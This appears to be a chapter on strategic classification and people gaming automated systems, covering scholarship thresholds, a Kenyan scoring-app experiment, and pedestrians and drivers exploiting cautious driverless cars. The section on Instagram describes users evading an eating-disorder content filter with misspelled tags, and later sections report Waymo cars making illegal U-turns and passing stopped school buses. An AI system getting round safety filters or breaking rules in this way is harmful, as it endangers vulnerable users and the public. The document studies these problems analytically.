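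Hardt and colleagues also tried their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. They estimated roughly how much revenue a spammer would lose by changing a message, for instance by removing a link to malware. Their classifier beat a standard one even when there was little gaming and the cost estimates were wrong. But they simulated the spammers' responses from assumed costs, so the test could not show how real spammers would behave.

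### An invented example: a threshold of 60

In a hypothetical case, a scholarship office scores applicants. True scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and people at 60 or above qualify. Coaching can add up to 15 points without making anyone a better student.

If nobody games, a threshold of 60 sorts perfectly. If everyone does, the same threshold also lets in applicants with true scores between 45 and 60, who make up 15% of the total. The office can anticipate this and ask for 75. Only applicants with true scores of at least 60 can reach that, so the rule sorts perfectly again.

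Now suppose that half the applicants game the rule, that they are as qualified as the rest, and that the office cannot tell who they are. Each extra point on the threshold keeps out 0.5% of applicants who would have gamed their way in, but it also keeps out 0.5% who qualify and don't game the rule.

| Threshold | Gamers wrongly accepted | Honest applicants wrongly refused | All mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
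| 60 | 7.5% | 0% | 7.5% |
| 65 | 5% | 2.5% | 7.5% |
| 70 | 2.5% | 5% | 7.5% |
| 75 | 0% | 7.5% | 7.5% |

Every threshold from 60 to 75 misclassifies 7.5% of applicants, so the office's choice within that range changes only who is harmed by the mistakes. At 75, the office refuses 37.5% of the honest applicants who qualify.

If a share *g* of applicants game and the threshold is *t*, the percentage of mistakes is

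g × (75 − t) + (1 − g) × (t − 60)

With 60% gaming, mistakes fall from 9% at a threshold of 60 to 6% at 75, so the strict rule is best. With 40% gaming the figures are reversed, and the office should ignore gaming altogether. A small error in estimating how many people game can therefore move the best threshold from one end of the range to the other. (If scores were bunched instead of evenly spread, the best threshold could lie somewhere in between.)

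The choice also depends on which mistake the office considers worse. If a wrongful award is three times as bad as a wrongful refusal, the office should move to 75 once more than a quarter of applicants game the rule. If a wrongful refusal is three times as bad, the office should wait until more than three quarters do.

No threshold can get below 7.5% when half the applicants game, because the office can't tell a coached 70 from an honest one. To do better, it needs other information, which it could get by checking some applicants. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) proposes the risk of an audit as a tool that the field has neglected. With a threshold of 60, the office would know to check applicants who scored exactly 60, since every unqualified gamer who gets in would have that score. This would stop working once applicants heard about the checks and began aiming for 63.

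### Who pays for a stricter threshold

When everyone games, a threshold of 75 makes no mistakes, but it puts some people to trouble for nothing. Applicants with true scores between 60 and 75 qualified already, and now they need coaching to get what they deserved without it. Creditworthy Americans do something similar when they open extra credit lines to improve their credit scores, an example that Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, use to introduce the idea of social burden. They define it as the least that a person would have to spend to get accepted, averaged over everyone who deserves acceptance:

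social burden = E[lowest cost of reaching acceptance | the person qualifies]

In the scholarship example, the burden, measured in points of coaching, is 0 at a threshold of 60, about 0.3 at 65, 1.25 at 70 and 2.8 at 75. It grows faster as the threshold rises because each increase requires more coaching from the people already affected and also affects new people.

Milli and colleagues prove that an institution cannot avoid this trade-off if its applicants respond optimally and need more money or effort to raise their apparent merit further. Any rule that is more accurate than the one that ignores gaming also imposes a larger burden. The rule that fully anticipates gaming has the highest accuracy and the largest burden of all the rules worth considering. They argue that most institutions should choose a rule between these two. If everyone games, a scholarship threshold of 70 wrongly accepts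 5% of applicants but imposes less than half the burden of a threshold of 75.

The burden measure counts what a qualified person would have to spend, whether or not she spends it, so it stays the same when only half the applicants game the rule. In that case, moving the cutoff from 60 to 75 raises the burden from 0 to 2.8 points without reducing the total number of mistakes.

The burden can also fall more heavily on disadvantaged groups, and Milli and colleagues show that the gap widens as the institution becomes more accurate. Suppose coaching costs one group twice as much per point, so its members can afford to add only 7.5 points. Even if they all game the rule, those with true scores between 60 and 67.5 cannot reach 75. The office refuses 19% of the qualified people in this group and none in the other. An office that looked only at its overall error rate could miss this if the group were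 small.

### Retraining with a mixed population

The scholarship office could refit its threshold every year instead of estimating how many people game, using that year's scores and later evidence of who was qualified. Suppose half the applicants game and the office starts at 75. The gamers who can reach 75 do so, and the others have no reason to raise their scores. Everyone left with a score between 60 and 75 is therefore honest and qualified, so a threshold of 60 would appear to make no mistakes.

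The office switches to 60, and the next year the gamers with true scores from 45 to 59 all score exactly 60. A threshold of 61 would have excluded them, so the office raises it to 61, and most of them then score 61. If scores are whole numbers, the threshold rises by a point a year until it reaches 65. By then, so many honest, qualified people are below the threshold that going back to 60 looks better than raising it again, and the cycle restarts.

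Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021), in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, prove that this problem is general for rules with a single threshold. If everyone games optimally, or if nobody does, a performatively stable classifier exists, meaning one that retraining does not change. If a random share of people, however small, never game, no stable classifier exists. Retraining then moves the threshold back and forth between a level that doesn't account for gaming and a higher one, and the swings are widest when almost everyone games.

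The problem arises because perfect gamers never stop just below the threshold, so the data always make a slightly lower threshold look safer than it would be. The guarantee that retraining settles when people respond weakly does not apply here, because it requires a smooth loss and this one counts mistakes.

If people really gamed this precisely, scores would pile up at well-known cutoffs, with a gap just below. Jagadeesan and colleagues looked for this pattern in earlier research:

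- **Credit scores.** American lenders commonly used a cutoff of 620 for prime-rate loans, but a 2003 data set shows no break there.
- **Restaurant ratings.** Yelp rounds ratings to the nearest half star, which gives restaurants near a rounding point a reason to post fake reviews. The ratings show no significant jump at those points.
- **School exams.** Scores in New York's high-school exit exams did jump at the pass marks, because teachers were nudging pupils over the line as they graded. The jumps disappeared after New York reformed its grading in 2012.

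Unlike the teachers, most applicants do not know the exact rule and cannot set their exact score. A smooth curve does not prove that people are honest, because imprecise gaming would also produce one.

Jagadeesan and colleagues model clumsy gaming as "noisy response," in which each person responds optimally to the true threshold plus a random error. Suppose the threshold is 65 and an applicant has a true score of 62. If she thinks the threshold is 64, she stops at 64 and fails. If she thinks it is 68, she works for three points she did not need. Gamers therefore end up on both sides of the threshold and fill the gap, so a small change in the rule produces only a small change in the data. Even if some applicants never game, there is then always a threshold that is at least locally stable, meaning that the office has no reason to adjust it slightly.

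A designer who expects noisy responses also sets a lower threshold than one who expects perfect gaming. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove a broader version of this result for all models in which nobody spends more than acceptance is worth and a lower threshold never hurts anyone's chances. Among these models, the assumption of perfect gaming leads to the highest threshold and the largest social burden, which falls on qualified applicants.

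They suggest that a designer could estimate the noise and the costs by studying individuals before deploying anything. The model still relies on people's errors averaging out, but a rumour could mislead a whole town in the same direction.

### Paying people to game an app in Kenya

The theory requires an estimate of how hard it is for people to change their behaviour, which Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight set out to measure in a field experiment in Nairobi. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025) reports their latest results, which replace the figures in an earlier version, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020). They modelled their experiment on digital lenders, which score applicants on their phone use. By one estimate, 27% of Kenyan adults had a digital loan outstanding at the time. According to Bloomberg, one swindler studied a lender's approvals for months using 30 SIM cards,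 then took $30,000 in a day.

The experimenters recruited 1,557 people and installed an app on their phones that tracked more than 1,000 aspects of phone use. Regulations did not allow them to make loans, so they paid people according to what the app predicted about them. In some weeks the payment did not depend on behaviour, while in others they paid for one randomly chosen behaviour, for example 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. Paying for single behaviours showed how far people would change each one for money.

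In the last stage, people could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed, for example, that they were high earners or intelligent. The experimenters randomly assigned them to an ordinary rule or to one that anticipated gaming. They also randomly chose who saw the formula and a calculator showing how much people would earn for different behaviour. An example formula in the paper's online appendix (2026) started at 200 shillings, subtracted 1 for every 10 texts sent and another 1 for every 10 evening texts, and added 5 for every 10 calls made.

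The ordinary rule came from LASSO, a standard regression method that keeps only the most useful predictors. The anticipating rule assumed that the cost of changing a behaviour rises with the square of the change, which implies that

change in behaviour = reward per action ÷ cost parameter

The table shows both rules for guessing income.

| Behaviour | Cost parameter | Ordinary rule (cents per action) | Anticipating rule (cents per action) |
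|---|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | −0.395 | −0.107 |
| Texts received | 0.037 | +0.065 | 0 |
| Evening texts | 0.057 | 0 | −0.121 |
| Calls made | 0.480 | +0.625 | +0.542 |

For a typical person, the formula predicts about 11 fewer texts sent a week under the ordinary rule and about three fewer under the anticipating rule. It predicts roughly one extra call under either rule. The anticipating rule therefore relies less on texts, which are easy to change, and keeps most of the weight on calls.

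If everyone sent 11 fewer texts, it would do no harm, because the rule could subtract the same amount from every payment, just as a threshold of 75 cancels out 15 points of coaching. The harm comes from differences between people. Björkegren and colleagues estimate that a person at the 90th percentile of gaming ability finds it twice as easy to change her behaviour as a person at the 10th. When they left the unexplained part of these differences out of their model, it predicted the rules' errors no better than assuming that nobody would respond. When they assumed far too much variation, it predicted the errors worse than assuming no response.

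Differences in people's ability to game a screening rule can even help. If the people who find gaming easiest are also the ones a lender wants to reach, their gaming helps the lender identify them.

The next table shows how far payments typically were from what people should have received, averaged over all the challenges. The figures are root mean squared errors in dollars.

| Condition | Ordinary rule | Anticipating rule |
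|---|---|---|
| No incentive to game | 3.66 | 3.74 |
| Formula hidden | 3.78 | 3.71 |
| Formula shown, model's prediction | 7.78 | 4.02 |
| Formula shown, actual result | 4.64 | 4.13 |

When people could see the formula, the anticipating rule's error was significantly lower than the ordinary rule's, by 11% (p = 0.021). For income alone, the difference was smaller and could easily be chance (p = 0.495). With the formula hidden, neither rule was significantly better at the usual threshold. Compared with hiding the ordinary rule, publishing it raised the error by 23%, while publishing the anticipating rule raised it by 9.3%. A lender that has to explain its decisions would therefore gain most from anticipating how customers will respond.

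The model predicted that the ordinary rule's error would roughly double once people saw the formula, but the actual increase was far smaller. Anticipating gaming still helped, even though people gamed less effectively than predicted.

When people could see the formula, 75.4% of the estimated changes in behaviour were in the direction that earned more money, compared with 38.5% when it was hidden. Secrecy seems to have worked here, but each challenge lasted less than a week, whereas the swindler with the SIM cards had months to learn. The rules were also weak predictors to begin with, since the phone data explained only about 3% of the variation in income. A lender with a better predictor might have more to lose from gaming.

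Measuring costs this way is expensive, so Björkegren and colleagues also asked 171 people to guess how Kenyans would respond to the rewards. The guesses correlated with the measured costs at 0.30. In simulations, a rule built on the guesses predicted income considerably better than the ordinary rule did, and predicted intelligence about as well. Asking people who know the users is a cheap first step when an experiment is impossible.

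### Misspelled tags on Instagram

A safety filter is also a screening rule, and users can often change the features it checks with almost no effort. In the early 2010s, Instagram tried to limit posts that promoted eating disorders by blocking searches for some of the tags they used and putting warnings on others. Stevie Chancellor and co-authors (2016) studied the effects in *#thyghgapp*, using 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014.

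After Instagram restricted certain tags, users switched to misspelled versions, which became more complex over time. Posts with the new spellings drew 15% to 30% more likes and comments than posts with the original ones. They also mentioned self-harm, isolation and thoughts of suicide more often than posts in the wider community, according to *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn’t Help* (2016), Georgia Tech's announcement of the study.

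The announcement's full title adds that banning words "makes it worse", but the study can't establish that. Instagram did not restrict tags at random, and the people who kept posting under odd spellings may have been the most committed or the most unwell from the start. People who gave up when a search failed left no misspelled posts to count. As with the scholarship threshold, the restriction may have put off casual users and hardly affected determined ones. The study does establish that banning words did not break up the community.

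A follow-up study suggests that evading the filter was not the only reason for the spellings. Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues (2017), in *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia*, analysed more than two million Instagram posts and found that the variants became more frequent and moved further from the original word. Newcomers used the most extreme ones. Stewart and colleagues point out that distinctive spelling also helps a community build solidarity and set itself apart. A newcomer who copies a tag from other members needs no belief about Instagram's filter, so her behaviour is not strategic, but it still defeats the filter.

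These posts are more than a decade old, and today's language models can often recognise a misspelled word from its context. To get past a filter that analyses the whole post, users would have to change what they say, which is harder for them than changing a few letters.

The Georgia Tech researchers suggested leaving the tags searchable but showing anyone who selected one links to organisations that offer help. They also suggested that Instagram could offer recovery-related terms in the search box instead of similar tags. They had not tested either idea, but both would give users less reason to invent new spellings.

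## Cautious driverless cars and the drivers around them

People who share a road with a driverless car can learn its rule more easily than Instagram's users could guess which spellings its filter would miss, because they see the car stop. If they conclude that it always gives way, some start to go first even when the car has priority, and its passengers lose time. Laboratory studies show this clearly, while traffic data are consistent with it but don't prove it. Designers have tried small threats, capped punishments and a more assertive driving style, each of which relies on its own assumption about how people will react.

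### Chicken at the crosswalk

In the game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (Millard-Ball, 2016) applies the game to a pedestrian and a car that meet at a crosswalk. The payoffs in the table are invented, with the pedestrian's listed first in each cell. Waiting lowers either side's payoff by 1 for lost time, and a collision lowers the pedestrian's by 1,000 and the car's by 100.

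| | Car gives way | Car drives on |
|---|---|---|
| **Pedestrian goes** | 0, −1 | −1,000, −100 |
| **Pedestrian waits** | −1, −1 | −1, 0 |

Two outcomes are Nash equilibria: the pedestrian goes and the car gives way, or the pedestrian waits and the car drives on. There is also an equilibrium in which both sides randomise. Local custom helps decide which outcome occurs. UC Santa Cruz's *Driving Change*, an article about Millard-Ball's research, points out that pedestrians in Manhattan often assert their right of way and drivers usually slow down for them. In many other American cities, pedestrians let cars go first even though the law gives pedestrians priority at crosswalks.

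A pedestrian can't be sure that a human driver has seen her. If *p* is the probability that the car fails to stop, her average payoff is −1,000*p* from going first and −1 from waiting, so she should go only if *p* is below 1 in 1,000. If one driver in 200 is drunk, distracted or unwilling to stop, her average payoff from going is −5, so she waits. If a driverless car fails to stop only once in 100,000 encounters, her average payoff from going is −0.01, so her best response is to go first, whatever the local custom.

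In this game the car is a Stackelberg leader that has committed to giving way. Unlike Conitzer's leader, who gained from her commitment, the car loses from its own, because giving way suits the follower. It would gain by committing to drive on regardless. Millard-Ball remarks that behaving like a sociopath is a good way to win at chicken, and that driverless cars cannot do it.

The pedestrian still needs to leave the car enough distance to brake, and she has to recognise it as driverless. Cars run by Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, are easy to recognise. Rahmani, Calvert and colleagues (2024) note in *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* that the sensors on the roofs and sides of Waymo's cars distinguish them from ordinary vehicles.

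Someone who steps out in the middle of a block because a driverless car has to brake is taking advantage of the car, but a pedestrian who goes first at a marked crosswalk may just be using a right that she was afraid to use before. Owners of driverless cars could also take advantage of each other. Millard-Ball suggests that their cars might cut in front of other driverless cars because those will brake.

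Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles* describes three long-term outcomes that Millard-Ball considers possible. Pedestrians may take over city centres, with cars dropping people off at the edge. Cities may put up fences and fine people who step into the road. Or travellers may go back to driving themselves, because pedestrians still hesitate in front of a human driver.

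These predictions come from a model, but anecdotes that fit them are easy to find. In InsideEVs' *Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos. It's Not Just Her*, a driver says she goes first at stop signs whenever the other car is a Waymo because she knows it will stop. One driver's video is little evidence of how common this is.

### Threatening not to stop

A car that lets every pedestrian go first makes no progress on a busy street. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem. *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust* (2022), a review by researchers at the universities of Leeds and Lincoln, argues that the car needs a credible threat. With the payoffs in the table, if the car drove on in slightly more than 1 in 1,000 encounters, the pedestrian's best response would be to wait.

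The review's own model, Sequential Chicken, spreads this decision over several turns. A pedestrian and a car approach the same point along a row of squares. On each turn, both choose at the same time whether to move one square or two, and the game ends when one gets past the point or they collide. A computer solves the game backwards from the end. Each position can lead to four others, depending on the two choices, and its value is the equilibrium value of the small game those four form.

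In the solution, each side becomes more likely to slow down as the two get closer. The chance that at least one has already slowed down approaches certainty but never reaches it. The remaining chance of a collision, though very small, gives the pedestrian a reason to let the car pass.

If everyone understood the car's threat not to stop and acted in their own interest, the car would seldom carry it out. But a toddler or a man reading his phone does not respond to threats, and would be hit by a car that could have stopped. This failure, which happens when people are less strategic than the car's designers assumed, is much worse than that of an always-yielding car, which fails because people are more strategic than assumed. The review allows for a smaller penalty than a collision, such as coming uncomfortably close.

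*Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026) reports the first test of Sequential Chicken with a real vehicle. Each of 27 volunteers crossed the path of a small driverless car 20 times. For safety, the car's top speed was 0.2 metres per second, and the volunteers had to take small steps from tile to tile so that they moved proportionally slowly. A person in the car held a switch that cut the power when released.

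Soni and Fox recorded 572 moments when a pedestrian and the car were on course to collide, and the pedestrian eventually went first in 57% of them. The closer people got to the car, the more likely they were to have yielded, much as the model predicts. But the model fitted best when a collision was treated as no worse than losing three seconds. The car's software used a figure of 100 seconds, based on earlier studies. A car this slow could hardly hurt anyone, so people may have been avoiding the discomfort of a near miss more than an injury.

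The pedestrians also knew that the person in the car could stop it with an emergency switch, which was there to protect them. That person had to use the switch three times. Each time, the pedestrian said afterwards that they had been deliberately testing this safeguard and would have been less aggressive without it.

### Punishing bullies on a one-lane bridge

A car can also discourage bullying by making the bully wait. *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2019) tested this in an online game with American workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk. A participant and a virtual driverless car started on opposite sides of a one-lane bridge, and whichever started closer to it had the right of way. Each participant played 20 rounds and started closer in half of them. A round paid 13 cents, minus one cent for every two seconds the participant took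 to cross.

For 18 participants, the car was always cautious. It tried to cross when it had the right of way but backed off the bridge if the participant drove onto it. Cooper and colleagues counted a round as bullying if the participant made the car back off and finished first, or blocked it until the 26-second time limit.

The other 37 participants met a car that behaved the same way until they bullied it. In the next round, it drove onto the bridge first and crept across, honking the whole time. If the participant then followed the rules, the car became cooperative again.

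| | Always-cautious car | Punishing car |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 18 | 37 |
| Bullied at least once | 16 | 31 |
| Bullied exactly once | 0 | 14 |
| Called their own driving fair | 32% | 73% |
| Called the car's driving fair | 91% | 85% |

Participants who met the cautious car usually needed several rounds to discover that it would back off, and then tended to bully it at every opportunity. Everyone who bullied it once did so again, while almost half of those who bullied the punishing car stopped after one round (p = 0.0016). Most of the others stopped after a few more.

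Only 32% of these people thought they had driven fairly, and one explained that the other car was "completely submissive". This suggests that, like the people who took advantage of a cooperative AI in the laboratory games, they understood that the car was treating them well and went first anyway. Perhaps more surprisingly, although the punishing car had made many participants sit through a long delay, 85% called its driving fair, not significantly fewer than for the cautious car.

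### How the capped punishment works

The harshest punishment in this game would be to block the bridge forever, but then the car would never get across either. Cooper and colleagues instead computed what they call a Stackelberg punishment. The car is the leader and chooses its policy π to

maximise V_car(π, BR(π)), subject to V_driver(π, BR(π)) ≤ θ

Here BR(π) is the driver's best response to the policy, and V_car and V_driver are their average payoffs. The cap θ is the most the driver can earn in the punished round. So the car maximizes its own average payoff while keeping the driver's at or below the cap.

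To solve this, they reduced the game to four positions for each car and ten decisions for each side, which gives a tree of about 2.6 million nodes. The algorithm starts at the ends of the tree and works back. At each node it lists the pairs of car and driver payoffs that the car could bring about, including by lottery. For each driver payoff, it keeps the pair with the highest payoff for the car. At the starting position it picks the best remaining pair that stays within the cap.

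The result depends on where the designer sets the cap, θ. At 12 cents or more, the car lets the driver cross first. Between 10 and 12 cents, it takes the bridge and crosses as fast as it can. Below 10 cents, it takes the bridge and crosses more slowly than it needs to, with a longer delay the lower the cap. Cooper and colleagues chose 2 cents, at which the car blocked the driver for 18 seconds. Without a cap, the car's best policy would be to bully the driver in every round.

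These thresholds also show why the punishment worked. In the simplified game, a driver earns about 12 cents by crossing first and 10 by crossing second, so bullying gains about 2 cents, while the punished round costs at least 8. A participant had to remember only one round to see that bullying lost money. Many may have needed the horn to connect the punishment with their bullying. Cooper and colleagues mention that without the horn, people did not understand why the car was behaving that way. The experiment did not test the horn and the punishment separately.

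On a real road, this policy would be hard to justify. The game pairs the same two cars 20 times, but a real bully would be gone by the next bridge, so a car that punished in the "next round" would be holding up a stranger. To identify the bully, the company would have to record number plates and share them across its fleet, which seems out of proportion to a few lost seconds. The punishment would also delay the car's own passenger and anyone queuing behind, including an ambulance. The car could mistake a driver who misjudged the distance for a bully. A real driver stuck behind a honking car for 18 seconds can also do things that the game did not allow, such as trying to squeeze past.

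A milder policy is easier to defend. A car that has the right of way and is already on the bridge could stay where it is instead of reversing, as long as the other driver has room to stop. This removes the reward for bullying without adding a penalty or requiring the car to recognise anybody, but it does depend on the other driver watching the road.

### Shorter gaps in front of Waymo cars

The bridge game and the slow-motion crossings both took place under artificial conditions. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) studies ordinary traffic, using 25,906 short recordings from the sensors on Waymo's cars. It compares cases where a human driver changed lanes and cut in front of the Waymo car with cases where one cut in front of a nearby human driver.

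| | In front of the Waymo car | In front of a human driver |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-ins | 706 | 3,172 |
| Median gap | 7.58 m | 9.57 m |
| Gap under 10 m | 68.0% | 51.8% |
| Gap under 5 m | 9.1% | 14.4% |
| Median speed of the car cutting in | 51.7 km/h | 37.7 km/h |
| Median gap at similar speeds | 7.51 m | 9.25 m |

The two-metre difference is far too large to be chance, though it is small compared with how much gaps vary within each group. The counts in the first row do not show how often drivers cut in on a Waymo, because each recording contains one Waymo and usually many other vehicles.

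Speed does not explain all of the difference. The cut-ins in front of Waymo cars happened on faster roads, but the difference was still 1.74 metres when Alhuraish and colleagues kept only cases in which the vehicle behind was travelling at 40 to 65 km/h. Other traffic conditions may matter, because some of the human drivers were up to 75 metres away from the Waymo car, possibly in denser traffic.

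Alhuraish and colleagues also report that the speed difference between the car cutting in and the car behind it was 80% larger when the car behind was a Waymo. They interpret this as drivers closing in faster because they expect the Waymo to accommodate them. But they define the difference as the speed of the car cutting in minus the speed of the car behind it, so a positive value means the gap is growing. In 91% of the cut-ins in front of a Waymo, the gap was not shrinking when the other car entered the lane, which makes a short gap less dangerous than it sounds.

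The figures for very short gaps are evidence against simple exploitation. If drivers pushed in front of Waymo cars because they expected no consequences, gaps under 5 metres should be more common in front of Waymos than in front of human-driven cars, but they are rarer. Alhuraish and colleagues suggest that a Waymo reliably slows down and widens such gaps. Human drivers may also speed up to keep others out, which would create more very short gaps in front of their cars.

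Even for gaps between 5 and 10 metres, the data don't show whether drivers are exploiting the car's caution or justifiably trusting it. One driver may push in because the car will brake, while another may think 7.5 metres is safe in front of a car that is never distracted by a phone. Both rely on the same true belief about the car, and their behaviour looks the same in the recordings. To tell them apart, researchers would need to know what the drivers intended, or whether they cut in closer after meeting more Waymo cars.

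The right design depends on why drivers cut in closer. Alhuraish and colleagues recommend that driverless cars keep an extra buffer of at least two metres when other vehicles could cut in. If drivers cut in closer because they trust the car, the buffer restores a safety margin. If they do it because the car gives way, a longer gap encourages more of them to cut in, and the next set of recordings would seem to justify an even longer buffer. This is the same retraining loop that performative prediction describes for loan applicants.

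Earlier experiments found similar behaviour. In a Texas experiment by Rahmati and co-authors (2019), people drove closer behind an automated Chevrolet Bolt than behind a human driver. Soni, Reddy and co-authors (2022) found in a Dutch field experiment that people accepted smaller gaps around an automated vehicle and followed it more closely, and attributed this to people exploiting its defensive driving. Studies of Waymo's recordings have also found that human drivers leave a shorter time gap when following an automated car.

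Rahmani and colleagues summarise several objections to this research. In one study, drivers' reactions depended on their trust in the technology, and only "believers" followed more closely. In another, only moderate and aggressive drivers became more aggressive around automated cars. A change in the average may therefore come from a minority of drivers, as with gaming by loan applicants. Other researchers warn that recordings made by the automated car itself may be biased, for instance because its sensors have a better view of the gap directly ahead than of one between two cars further off.

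### Planning on another driver's reaction

Interaction-aware planners use the reaction model, which assumes that the other driver just picks their own best response to the car's current move. Dorsa Sadigh and co-authors published the best-known early example in 2016. For each manoeuvre the car could make, their planner predicts the driver's response, then picks the manoeuvre with the best result for the car.

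The designers estimated the driver's goals from examples of human driving. The planner computes the car's moves only a few moments ahead, as if the driver already knew them, and recalculates as the situation changes. Some of the resulting behaviour looks socially skilled, although nobody programmed it. At an intersection, for example, the simulated car edged backwards to get a human driver to go first.

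Suppose the car merges 8 metres ahead of a driver who is going 4 metres per second faster. The planner predicts that she will brake at once, at 2 metres per second squared. If she does, she slows to the car's speed in two seconds and closes 4 metres of the gap, leaving 4 metres. If she starts to brake one second late, she closes 4 metres before braking and another 4 while braking, leaving no gap. If she doesn't brake, she hits the car after two seconds.

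A driver may fail to brake for a merging car because she hasn't seen it. Or she may have seen it, know that it will abandon the merge if she keeps going, and keep going to make it back out. The planner's model leaves out both drivers, and in the first second they look identical from the car. Mistaking a bluffing driver for an inattentive one loses the car a few seconds, but the opposite mistake may cause a crash. A safer planner would therefore begin a merge only if the car could still get out of the way when the driver did not react. But drivers who notice this can make the car back out every time, so it would lose some of the progress that the planner was meant to deliver.

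### Waymo becomes "confidently assertive"

Waymo's cars were known for years as extremely polite drivers, but the company changed this in 2025. SFist, a San Francisco news site, relayed a San Francisco Chronicle report that the cars had begun rolling forward at crosswalks when a pedestrian had nearly finished crossing. *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) described cars that moved off at a four-way stop without waiting their turn and changed lanes in a tunnel. One regular passenger, who used to avoid taking Waymos downtown because they got stuck behind parked cars, told Bindley that they now drove as well as an Uber driver.

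Chris Ludwick, a product director at Waymo, told Bindley that the company had been trying to make the cars "confidently assertive". Ludwick said Waymo needed this to expand in a city as busy as San Francisco, because cars that are too passive disrupt traffic. For instance, a car stuck behind a stopped delivery truck must either block the street or cross a double yellow line, and Waymo's cars now cross the line as a human driver would.

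Rahmani and colleagues' study of intersections without traffic lights gives this argument some support. Automated cars there kept larger safety margins than human drivers, but the cars' caution could surprise the people around them and create new risks.

David Margines, another product director, gave the Chronicle a second reason, that an assertive driver is more predictable and does what people expect other humans on the road to do. He means that people can tell what the car is about to do. This differs from the predictability that pedestrians exploit in Millard-Ball's crosswalk model, which is knowing that the car will give way whatever they do. A car could be predictable in Margines's sense, by moving off promptly when its turn comes, without yielding to everyone who pushes in.

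Neither of them said that people had been exploiting the cars. Bindley compares the cars to a nice guy who is tired of people taking advantage of him, but the comparison is her own. The change in driving style is therefore weak evidence of how much people bullied the cars.

It is also unclear whether the new style discourages bullying. Moving off more quickly gives people fewer openings. But if the car still brakes for anyone who steps out or pulls across, people who test it will learn that they can still make it give way. The drivers in Sagheb and colleagues' study did learn to get past an assertive car. The cut-in study cannot settle the question for Waymo, because it used a dataset that Waymo researchers first described in 2021, well before the change.

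Cars that drive more like humans can also break traffic rules as humans do. One of Bindley's examples is a Waymo that made an illegal U-turn in front of police in San Bruno, California, in September 2025. State law at the time did not let the officers ticket a car without a driver. Ludwick would not discuss particular incidents but said that Waymo designs its software to respect the rules of the road, which sometimes conflict.

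### Crash statistics and recalls

By December 2025, Waymo's cars had driven 100 million miles without a human driver. According to Bindley, the company reported 91% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers have. A small increase in risk from the new, assertive style would leave most of that advantage. But the figure combines miles from before and after the change, so it can't show which style is safer. Margines said that Waymo's data showed an improvement, though SFist had not seen the data. The company could test the claim by randomly assigning the two styles to cars on the same streets.

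Regulators have raised other problems. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its cars could slow or stop for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, then pass it. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, began to review that fix in November 2026. Most of the incidents had happened after Waymo said the update was complete. NHTSA and the National Transportation Safety Board are also investigating a January 2026 crash in which a Waymo struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica.

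On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways. The department acted because Waymos had repeatedly entered active construction zones, including one incident involving three of the cars on Highway 101, according to Paoletto (2026) in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. It also cited a Waymo's attempt to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. Waymo then stopped driving on freeways nationwide. The company had already halted freeway rides in California once that year, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

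About a week later, Waymo filed two recalls covering all 4,488 of its vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One concerned closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on the remedy when it announced the recall. The other concerned intersections where police direct traffic by hand. That recall followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed an officer's directions and something then briefly blocked the officer from view (Claims Journal, 2026, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*).

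The regulators' stated reasons do not support blaming these incidents on the new driving style. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions*, attributes the attempt to pass the patrol cars to software that can't always interpret an unfamiliar situation. A human driver who had never seen police weave across a freeway would probably guess that the officers wanted everyone to stay behind them. To make that guess, the car needs a model of what the officers are trying to get other people to do, which neither a cautious nor an assertive driving style provides.

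The crash statistics are little help in judging this weakness. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents, and a car that passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone does not appear in the statistics either.

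## Learning goals from people who are trying to teach

Highway patrol officers sometimes weave across a freeway to tell the drivers behind them to slow down. People also use their actions to communicate with a machine once they know it is learning from them. Most of the people described so far wanted something that the system's designers didn't want to give them. Here the machine is meant to pursue the same goal as the person, but only the person knows what that goal is. If the machine misjudges whether she is trying to teach it, it can still learn the wrong goal. On present evidence, it is usually safer to assume that she isn't teaching, though this sometimes leaves her with no way to correct the machine.

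### The assistance game

The standard method for learning a goal from behaviour is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). An algorithm observes a person's actions and looks for a reward function, a score for each outcome, that those actions would maximise. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) identifies two problems with this method. First, a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning should learn to bring her coffee, but IRL could teach it to want coffee for itself. Second, IRL assumes that she makes the coffee efficiently, as if no robot were there. If she wants the robot to learn, she might also show it where the spare coffee is, even though that doesn't help her make her own cup.

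Their alternative is the assistance game. A human and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which depends on the state of the world *s*, the human's action a_H, the robot's action a_R, and θ, which describes what the human wants. The human knows θ, while the robot starts with only a probability for each possible value. The robot benefits from learning what the human wants, and the human benefits from helping it learn, so nobody has to program teaching or learning as a separate aim.

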